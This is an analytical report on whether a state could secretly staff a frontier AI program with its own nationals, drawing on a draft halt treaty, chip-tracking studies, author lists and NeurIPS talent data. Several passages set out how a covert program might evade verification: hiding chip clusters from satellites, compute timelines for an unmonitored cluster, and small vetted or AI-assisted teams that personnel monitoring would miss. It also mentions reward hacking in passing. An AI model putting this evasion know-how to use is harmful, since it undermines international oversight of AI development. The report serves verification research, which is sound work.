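# Could a State Staff a Secret Frontier AI Program from Its Own Nationals?

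## What is a covert frontier AI program, and why does its staffing matter?

A frontier AI program is an effort to build general-purpose AI models that are at or near the level of the strongest models of the time. Companies such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China run such programs openly, offering their models to the public, publishing papers and advertising for staff. A covert program is a frontier program that a state runs in secret, either in breach of an agreement or to surprise its rivals.

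Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to frontier AI. No government would keep to those limits for long if it suspected a rival of secretly exceeding them, so any agreement would need verification, meaning ways for the parties to check each other's compliance. One way is to monitor the few specialists who can build a frontier model. A state that lacks them has to hire abroad, where other governments may notice. A state that could fill every technical job with its own nationals (its citizens, wherever they trained) would avoid that exposure. How far China, the United States, the Gulf states and other middle powers could do this is uncertain, and the answer affects how much a monitor can learn from watching specialists.

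### The agreement that such a program might breach

No agreement limits frontier AI. China and the United States, the two leading countries, have only announced that they will resume their official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), however, drafted a strict treaty in full, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which holds that AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Their treaty would halt progress toward such systems, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and decide its policy by consensus, and a technical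 body would do the daily checking.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Both limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 as of 2025, the first of which was GPT-4. Anyone who trained a new frontier model with today's methods would clearly breach the draft's ban.

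A second limit covers hardware. The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The cap is this low so that a cluster outside monitoring would take a long time to reach 10^24 FLOP. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at full rated speed would need two years to reach that total, though only about a week to reach 10^22.

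The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much stronger or much cheaper to train, because better methods can substitute for chips. Inspectors could demand access to a suspect site within 24 hours. Penalties range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military strikes on the offending facility. Scher and colleagues list covert state projects inside member countries among the ways the halt might fail, though they thought in 2025 that large secret state AI facilities probably did not yet exist. They also concede that there is currently no political will for the treaty. The draft is useful here as a concrete example of what a covert program would have to evade.

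### Chips, data, methods and people

The three inputs that drive AI progress are computing power, data and algorithms (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). People turn these into a working model, relying partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work and that papers and manuals do not fully convey.

Chips are a separate obstacle, and may be a bigger one than staffing. Under the halt, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, so a covert program would need a secret factory or chips the state had set aside beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Hiding existing chips is more feasible. Of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten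 think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for.

A large site is hard to hide from satellites. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, while a hundred fit in a shipping container with nothing unusual outside. In a single study, one researcher's image classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, but the owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they expect the larger size to be difficult to conceal. They think verification is most likely to fail because of hidden capacity, and Scher agrees.

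A monitor may never be sure that no hidden cluster exists, but a state that wants one must still divert thousands of chips before inspectors arrive, then power and cool them unnoticed for as long as the work lasts. A country with many engineers and few untracked chips would run out of chips before it ran out of engineers.

A cluster at the lower end of that range, with 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that amount.

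Skilled staff could get more out of such a cluster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If a secret team matched that pace for two years, its 10,000 chips would do what had taken 90,000 at the start. The team almost certainly could not match it, because that rate comes from research worldwide. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though the paper labels this speculative. But with no progress elsewhere, even slow improvement, which requires capable researchers, would give a cheating state a lead.

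### Why monitors would watch people

Much of that research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method would reliably find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so the team would eventually need a big cluster. In the early stages, though, a monitor would have little to look at except the researchers.

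Personnel monitoring is a form of verification that involves tracking known experts, interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. It is based on the small size of the talent pool. A country's talent pool is the people who could fill a frontier program's technical jobs, a far smaller group than all its AI workers. Scher puts the number of researchers worldwide who matter to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had earlier estimated that there were "hundreds to thousands" of experts in frontier AI and chipmaking, and proposed checking that they were not working on secret national projects.

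Experts also leave records when they sign papers, speak at conferences, change employers and write to colleagues abroad. A visible researcher is someone whom foreign observers could identify as a frontier AI expert from these records. If a dozen visible researchers in one country stop publishing in the same year and no employer will account for them, a foreign agency has a reason to look closer. The draft treaty would make such scrutiny routine through interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and resident auditors at risky organizations. A precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills.

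The staff of a covert program can also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate layers of verification, and three of them (whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work) depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. These three are available now, while the technical layers need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests that rules on data-center AI could be verified "within a few years", but only if governments make a serious effort.

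Baker and colleagues see two weaknesses in personnel monitoring. A state could confine the work to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and AI systems could take over the work, leaving fewer people to watch. Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, and that a violator who had such systems would need only computing power. Baker and colleagues think that even then some people would remain as managers, overseers and data-center crews. But these jobs don't require rare expertise, so a state could easily fill them with its own citizens. Personnel monitoring is therefore most useful if an agreement comes soon.

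### Foreign hires and foreign training

Foreign staff would make a monitor's job easier at nearly every step. A foreign specialist needs a visa or some other way in. Recruiters have to find the person, make an offer and send money, and Scher suggests that agencies use financial intelligence to spot this kind of hiring. Scher also suggests sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a banned project. Specialists abroad could then never be certain that a secret offer was genuine. After a foreigner was hired, relatives and old colleagues at home would wonder where the person had gone.

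Foreign staff may also leave. A state can stop its own citizen with an exit ban, an official order not to leave the country. If it does the same to a foreigner, it risks a dispute with that person's government, which would draw the kind of attention a covert program most needs to avoid.

A program staffed only by nationals may still leave traces abroad, because some nationals may have trained there. A returnee is a national who studied or worked abroad and came back. A home-trained national has studied and worked only in their own country, as far as public records show. A program made up of returnees would have no foreign hires, but foreign universities, employers and immigration offices would hold files on most of its senior people.

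A Chinese project to build chipmaking equipment shows how a state can staff a secret technical program. Reuters (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Until then, only the Dutch company ASML had made one. Former ASML engineers built the prototype. According to NewsX's version of the story, one of them, a Chinese veteran of the company, received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognized former ASML colleagues inside who were also using aliases. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* describes the recruits as Chinese-born and traces the effort to hiring drives China had run abroad since 2019. Policy documents offered returning engineers 3 to 5 million yuan (up to $700,000) and help with housing.

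A count of foreign hires would have missed any of these engineers who had kept their Chinese citizenship, because they were returnees. The engineers' careers at ASML were still on record in the Netherlands, and a China analyst quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The public learned of the project only after the prototype was finished, when people with knowledge of it talked to reporters. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier.

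Home-trained nationals would give foreign governments less evidence, but they can still be visible. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, all of them visible researchers whether or not they have ever left China. The hardest home-trained people to spot would be those who have never published on frontier AI. One place to look for them is a defense-linked university, meaning a civilian or military university with close institutional ties to its country's armed forces or arms industry.

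Most data on AI talent do not record citizenship. They count researchers as coming from the country where they earned their undergraduate degree, so a Malaysian who took a first degree in Beijing counts as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American. These errors are probably small for large countries, but they could change the answer for a small state that sends many students abroad and teaches many foreigners at home.

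### Three questions and two expectations

Whether a state could staff a covert program from its own people breaks down into three questions.

- Are there enough skilled nationals? This concerns the size of the talent pool, and whether it includes the tacit knowledge that frontier work demands.
- Could enough of them be unknown to foreign observers? A country might have plenty of experts and find that every one of them is a visible researcher.
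- Could they keep the secret long enough to matter? Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that the next country after China was perhaps two years behind. Leads of that size suggest that a secret kept for a year or two could be worth having.

People who consider whether a state could staff a secret program with its own nationals tend to start from one of two expectations. One is that large countries now educate so many engineers that they don't need foreign hires, because the methods are mostly published and a state can pick the best few hundred from a very large pool. The other is that the skills are so rare, and so tied to experience inside a few companies, that foreign governments could list the people who have them and keep track of most. Scher and colleagues lean toward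 the second view, writing that it "may be feasible" to follow a significant fraction of the top researchers.

The two expectations concern different questions, and both could be right. China could have all the nationals it needs and still be unable to use them secretly if the capable ones are already known from their published papers. The disagreement is about how people become capable of frontier work. If a strong graduate can learn it in a year or two from published methods and a modest cluster, a state can train people unknown to foreign agencies. But if the know-how passes mainly from person to person inside the leading laboratories, a covert program has to draw on their current and former staff, and a monitor knows where to start looking.

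## How many people, with which skills, would it need?

The technical work of a frontier program falls into six jobs: preparing data, large-scale pretraining, writing the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, reinforcement learning, evaluation, and running the site. An able engineer can learn some of these by reading published papers and practicing on a small cluster, but others take experience that few people have had.

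### The six jobs

Data preparation comes first. Staff collect text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and choose how much of each kind the model will see. Most of this is ordinary data engineering on a very large scale. The hard part is choosing the mix, which engineers can learn by training small models on different mixtures, using few chips. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists 11 people who worked on data for pretraining (the main training run), 17 for a middle stage and 30 for the final one. The three lists contain 35 different people, seven of whom worked on all three stages.

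Experience is scarcest in pretraining. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, in a run that can last months, and the team has to use smaller tests to choose the model's size and design beforehand. Those tests can mislead. Scher cites research which found that several of the most important improvements gave different benefits at small and large scale. Once the run starts, someone has to notice when it is going wrong and decide whether to step in. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call this monitoring "particularly tricky" and say it relies on rules of thumb and interventions made on the fly. People learn to do this by working on large runs, and few such runs have ever taken place.

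A covert team would get little practice at large training runs. In two years of secrecy, 10,000 H100s would allow at most three runs of 10^26 FLOP, and one bad decision could waste a third of that time.

A large run also depends on software that coordinates thousands of chips. Engineers split the model across the chips, which exchange results at every step, so one dead or slow chip can hold up all the others. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four hours, and the software would have to save the model's state often and restart quickly. Nvidia, Meta and others publish code for much of this, and an engineer used to making many computers work together can learn it. But some faults appear only at scale, so engineers need access to a large cluster to learn to handle them. A program using domestically made chips with less mature software would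 have to solve more of these problems itself.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the labor goes into writing the tasks and scoring programs, which ordinary software engineers can do. It takes more experience to keep training stable and to catch reward hacking, when a model earns the score without doing the task. Teams can learn both skills on models much smaller than frontier models.

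Evaluation is mostly careful software work, though deciding what to measure takes more judgment than running the tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The routine takes at least one to two weeks per model. Staff connect the model to tools, try it on a small set of tasks and fix avoidable failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check suspicious successes by hand.

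Running the site means replacing failed chips and keeping the power, cooling and networks running. Technicians do this work in all kinds of data centers, and it requires no knowledge of AI.

A state short of experienced people would therefore struggle most with pretraining and cluster software. There is little hard evidence on how long a good engineer would need to learn data preparation, reinforcement learning or evaluation. Several months to a year seems a reasonable guess if someone on the team has done the job before.

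### Team sizes from author lists

Companies that publish a technical report on a model usually name the contributors. Scher and colleagues counted the names for six well-known models. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) names the 60 contributors to a South Korean model that was not among the strongest of its time.

| Model | Company | Year | People named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
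| Gemini 1.5 | Google (US) | 2024 | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta (US) | 2024 | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 2025 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 2024 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 2025 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2025 | 168 |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom (South Korea) | 2026 | 60 |

The Chinese lists are similar in length, and every American list is more than twice as long. Differences in scope probably explain part of the gap, since the American companies were building for huge numbers of users and Gemini 1.5 also handled images, audio and video. A covert program would have no customers and could drop most of that work.

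The lists also count people who did little of the technical work. The alphabetical list in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Cheon and colleagues separate 25 core contributors from 35 others, which suggests that well under half of the people on a typical list did most of the work. They also mark ten of the 60 as having since changed employer or affiliation, and a secret program could not let a sixth of its staff leave so freely.

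Contributor lists usually leave out the contractors who write and grade training examples, the technicians at the data center, and the outside programmers whose free software the team used. Anthropic and xAI build some of the strongest models but do not publish enough detail to count the people who built them. Two Chinese reports, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), list many contributors alphabetically without giving their jobs, so they don't help in estimating how many people a pretraining team needs.

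One paper's author list also understates how many people work on a series of models. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, tracked who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026. They counted 356 people, up from 223 a year earlier. More than half of those with known affiliations had worked only in China. Only 31 people appear on all seven papers, and that group stayed the same size while the total grew by 60 percent. This is the best public evidence that a frontier company can run on a stable core of a few dozen people, with a much larger and more changeable group around it. It isn't proof, because being listed on every paper could partly reflect seniority.

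### How many such people exist

Scher estimates that there are between thousands and tens of millions of relevant researchers worldwide, and gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. The low and high ends are so far apart because they are answers to different questions.

The low-end estimate covers the technical staff of the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names across six published lists, then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no list. That 2025 figure is probably too low now. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Their evidence for this is thin, mainly a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI research lab, said he would trust "sub-150" people with a hugely expensive training run.

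The middle estimate starts from the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Many of them study subjects far from frontier models, but most could read the relevant papers and run the experiments in them.

The larger numbers include people whose work or skills are much less relevant. Ten chip and hardware companies employ 896,000 people, though more than half work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues reach tens of millions by counting anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, citing the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken one popular online course. Someone who has finished that course could not run a pretraining team, but some of these people could help on one after a few more years of training.

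Thousands of people could do the scarce jobs now, and tens of thousands could fill the other jobs fairly soon. A monitor could try to follow 5,000 people but could not follow several million.

### When AI systems do the work

The numbers so far are for work done by people, but AI does more of that work each month. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks, mostly in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot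 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed the horizon doubling every four months, and its November update, which added much longer tasks, showed some abilities still growing exponentially.

Anthropic has published the most about its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Anthropic also says that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027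 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has large gaps because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

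Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the labor, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods require both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so improving two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

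Taken at face value, a tenfold speedup would let 20 people with such tools do the work of 200. Cotra thinks this understates the gain, because one person working ten times as fast doesn't spend time coordinating with nine colleagues.

A covert program would probably get less than this. It would need strong agents of its own, since renting an American model would leave records with an American company, and it would be short of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that extra computing power for experiments explains enough of the speed-up to bring AI's share below half. The argument uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a team with a tenth of a rival's experimental computing power would need about 6.6 times the rival's labor to match its pace (10^(0.45/0.55)). A tenfold gain from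 AI would cover that with little left over, and the agents would have to share the program's scarce chips with the experiments.

There is also good evidence that people are still needed most for the work in which frontier experience is rarest. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Reinforcement learning has made models good at work that software can check, but it is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to appear.

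METR also warns that its tasks resemble work a new hire could do without background knowledge, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and tacit knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with AI companies' internal records of real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured.

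These limits may not last. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. For now, though, AI is mainly replacing labor in jobs that an able engineer could have learned, such as writing code and running routine tests. It therefore reduces a program's headcount faster than its need for people who have managed a large training run. A smaller staff makes the program easier to keep secret, but it helps less if the state has no experienced people to begin with.

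### A low, a middle and a high figure

The estimates below count only technical staff, leaving out guards, builders and electricians, who need no knowledge of AI. "Experienced" means having worked on a training run or a cluster of thousands of chips, a looser test than Luan's.

| Figure | Technical staff | Experienced people among them | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60 | 25 | Strong AI agents on the program's own chips do most of the coding and routine experiments. The team follows published methods and takes over a working cluster. |
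| Middle | 200 | 50 | People lead every job, with AI help in coding. The program builds one line of models, has no customers and starts from mostly published methods. |
| High | 1,000 | 150 | AI gives little help. The program has to invent its own improvements for years, and write much of its own software for home-made chips. |

The low figure matches the size of the A.X K1 team and assumes that AI agents can make up the difference between that model and the frontier. It could be too high, but somebody has to watch a large training run day and night. Covering one position for all 168 hours of a week takes four or five people, so three positions take about 14, not counting anyone who prepares data or plans the next model.

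The middle figure is the size of the three Chinese author lists, rounded up. The estimate of 50 experienced people is higher than DeepSeek's steady core of 31 because some specialists would work on only one stage. The middle figure is the most realistic for a state that began soon, with the tools and published research of late 2026.

The high figure is close to the number of people listed in the Gemini 1.5 paper. It suits a program that has to keep advancing after an agreement has stopped open research everywhere, with no outside papers to copy. The figure of 150 experienced people is little more than a guess. It is 15 percent of the total, compared with about 9 percent for DeepSeek's core, because this program would have to find its own improvements.

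The low figure is about 1 percent of the 5,000 or so technical staff at leading companies in 2025, the middle figure 4 percent and the high figure 20 percent. If a state's citizens made up a tenth of that group, or 500 people, the state would have to recruit two in five of them to reach the middle figure, and their employers would notice. It would need only one in ten if it recruited just the 50 experienced people from the group and trained other engineers to fill the remaining jobs.

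## Where do top AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

Nobody has published the nationalities of the 5,000 or so people who do the technical work at the leading AI companies. The nearest substitute is a series of studies of people who write papers for NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a yearly machine learning meeting that is among the most selective in the field. NeurIPS papers list their authors and usually the authors' employers, so outsiders can trace these researchers' careers. The studies are good evidence of where research talent comes from and where it works, but weaker evidence of who could build a frontier model.

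### How the tracker counts people

MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank, began the series as the Global AI Talent Tracker. Its analysts sampled authors with papers at one year's conference and looked up where each person had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and ended up working. They treated the country of the first degree as the person's country of origin. They kept graduate students in the sample and counted their university as their workplace.

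MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) covers 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. China was already the largest source of researchers, as 29 percent of the sample had earned their first degree there, compared with 20 percent in the United States. But 59 percent of the sample worked or studied at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones. Of the authors with Chinese first degrees, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent in China. Among those in this group who had gone to graduate school in America, 88 percent stayed and 10 percent returned to China.

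MacroPolo repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The share of authors working in the United States had fallen to 42 percent, and the share working in China had risen to 28 percent. The share with a first degree from a Chinese university had reached 47 percent.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two groups then applied its method to that year's NeurIPS conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) uses a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang built a larger sample for Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It has 10,280 people, about 40 percent of all the authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie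 China finds* (2026) reports that they used the career histories researchers enter on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, and that AI tools processed the entries and people checked the results.

| Conference | Counted by | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US | China-educated who work in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 11% | 59% | 34% |
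| 2022 | MacroPolo | 47% | 28% | 42% | 57–58% (later estimates) |
| 2025 | The Economist | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

The two 2025 samples agree closely on the share of China-educated researchers who work in China, but they differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who are China-educated. That gap is probably too wide to be chance. Ma and Yang included only people with complete career histories, who may differ from other researchers. Ma and Yang also put the 2022 workplace shares at 46 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, slightly different from the earlier figures. By either count, China's workplace share more than tripled in six years.

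Far fewer researchers work in other countries. The Economist also counted lead authors on nearly all the 2025 papers by the country where they worked. China had 2,152 and the United States 1,810, together more than two-thirds of the total. South Korea came next with 244, followed by Britain with 230, Germany with 210 and Singapore with 157. The United Arab Emirates had 28 and Saudi Arabia 10. India also had 28, although it educates many more AI researchers than that. In 2019 nearly all India-educated authors worked abroad, and by 2022 only a fifth had stayed in India. South Korea, by contrast, keeps 77 percent of the researchers it educates.

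### China already hires very few foreigners

Ma and Yang's percentages also give a rough measure of how much China depends on foreign researchers. In their sample, 57 percent of people took a first degree in China, and 69 percent of those work there, or 39 percent of the whole sample. In total, 41 percent of the sample works in China. So about 19 in 20 researchers working in China also took their first degree there, and some of the rest must be Chinese citizens who went to college abroad.

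The same calculation for the United States gives about one in three. The other two-thirds went to college in other countries, though some have since become American citizens.

China's output of conference papers would hardly change if every foreigner left tomorrow. This is the strongest evidence in the data that China could staff a program with its own nationals, but it concerns research in general and doesn't show whether China's researchers learned what they know at home or abroad.

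The share of home-trained people among them is also high. According to The Economist, three-fifths of the China-educated authors in 2025 stayed in China for graduate school, and 28 percent of those who earned graduate degrees abroad had returned. This means that at most 11 of every 100 China-educated authors came back with a foreign graduate degree. Since 68 of every 100 work in China, at least 57 of those 68, or five in six, have no foreign graduate degree. Some of them will have spent time abroad as visitors or interns, so they aren't all home-trained in the strict sense.

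### Few leave America, but more never go

The rising number of researchers in China does not appear to come from a wave of departures from American laboratories. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) took the 100 China-educated researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample and looked up where they worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

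With a sample of only a hundred people, the true share moving to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. Even 18 percent would be far from an exodus. It is also close to the older pattern, in which around 90 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed long term.

The share of China-educated authors working in China doubled over the same six years mostly because the conference filled up with new people. Of every 100 China-educated authors in 2019, 34 worked in China and 56 in the United States. If a tenth of those 56 went home, the number in China would rise to about 40. Meanwhile, NeurIPS grew from 1,428 accepted papers to 5,823, and the China-educated share of authors rose from 29 to 51 percent. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, there were about 700 China-educated authors in 2025 for every 100 in 2019, and 68 percent of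 them, or about 480, worked in China. Even if all of the original 100 were still publishing, only about 40 of those 480 could be from that group. The other 440 or so are newcomers, and most of them never left China.

The proposed explanations fit this pattern because they mainly affect people starting their careers. US visa restrictions began to tighten in 2018 and most affect graduate students trying to enter the country. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026). China's AI industry also gives graduates a reason to stay. Ma told The News International that pay at Chinese AI companies is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's.

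Returns have also increased, from 12 percent of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist. Those figures cover graduates of universities anywhere outside China, including recent graduates. Sheehan and Zhuang's lower figure, ten in a hundred, covers only people who were already in the United States in 2019, which excludes anyone who had gone home by then. Younger graduates are probably more willing to return than people with established careers in America.

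Even a low rate of return can matter to a covert program, because such a program needs few people. Roughly 3,000 of the 2025 conference's authors had a Chinese first degree and worked at American institutions, if The Economist's 35 percent holds for all the authors. If a tenth of those 3,000 went home over the next six years, China would gain about 300 published researchers, while the middle estimate for a covert program is 50 experienced people. But only a minority of the 300 would have worked on a large training run, and all of them would be visible researchers.

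The United States still attracts far more talent than it loses. Ma and Yang count 30 China-educated researchers in the United States for every US-educated researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. In their sample, 2,145 more researchers work in the United States than were educated there, while 1,729 fewer work in China than were educated there.

### A first degree is not a passport

MacroPolo's tracker never recorded citizenship, although its wording sometimes implies that it did. In 2023 MacroPolo wrote that 42 percent of top researchers were "foreign nationals" working in a different country, but its analysts had found only that 42 percent worked outside the country of their first degree. Some of them had surely become citizens where they worked, and others had gone abroad for college and then come home.

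The error matters most for China-educated researchers in America, because a Chinese program could not count on the loyalty or legal obedience of those who have become American citizens. Counting all of these researchers in China's talent pool would overstate its size.

According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), non-citizens earn nearly half of the doctorates awarded in AI-related subjects in the United States. This figure can't be compared with the tracker's because it is based on citizenship and mostly covers people at the start of their careers.

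A researcher's workplace is no better guide to nationality. AI World, which counted the 2025 papers by institution, named the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi as a notable contributor. That is evidence that good research is done in the Emirates, but not that Emiratis did it.

### A paper is not a training run

NeurIPS covers a broad range of technical work, and a good paper may need only a mathematical argument or a model small enough to train on one machine. No study has measured how many of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference have worked on a large training run.

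There are signs that many top AI researchers have never managed a frontier training run. Google was the top workplace for NeurIPS authors in 2022, but by 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. According to Digital Science, a data company, 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Students can be excellent researchers, but few universities own a computing cluster large enough for them to learn how to manage a frontier run.

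The Economist gives a reason to distrust the comparison between the two countries. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and Chinese companies tend to publish their methods along with their models, while much of America's best talent now works in companies that publish little. The conference data therefore probably understate the number of strong researchers in the United States, and China's lead of 41 percent to 34 percent could be smaller, or absent, among people with frontier experience.

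Staff lists from American companies are a partial check on the conference data, and they differ from it in opposite directions. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 35 percent had a Chinese first degree. The GPT-5 share is lower partly because the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reported that seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. Eleven people are too few to generalize from, and Meta chose which names to announce. The two cases at least show that the conference share is a poor predictor for any one company.

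### The engineers who never publish

NeurIPS accepts papers for their new ideas. Engineers who spend three years making 10,000 chips work together reliably may never write one, nor may the people who clean training data or decide when to restart a training run. None of the samples include these people.

Broader headcounts do not fill the gap because they depend heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. Digital Science finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). But the Stanford report puts the United States ahead of all other countries "by far" in AI researchers and developers. The counts probably conflict because the Stanford report includes developers, and people who write software for a living far outnumber those who write papers. Neither source separately counts the few thousand people who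 have worked on a frontier model.

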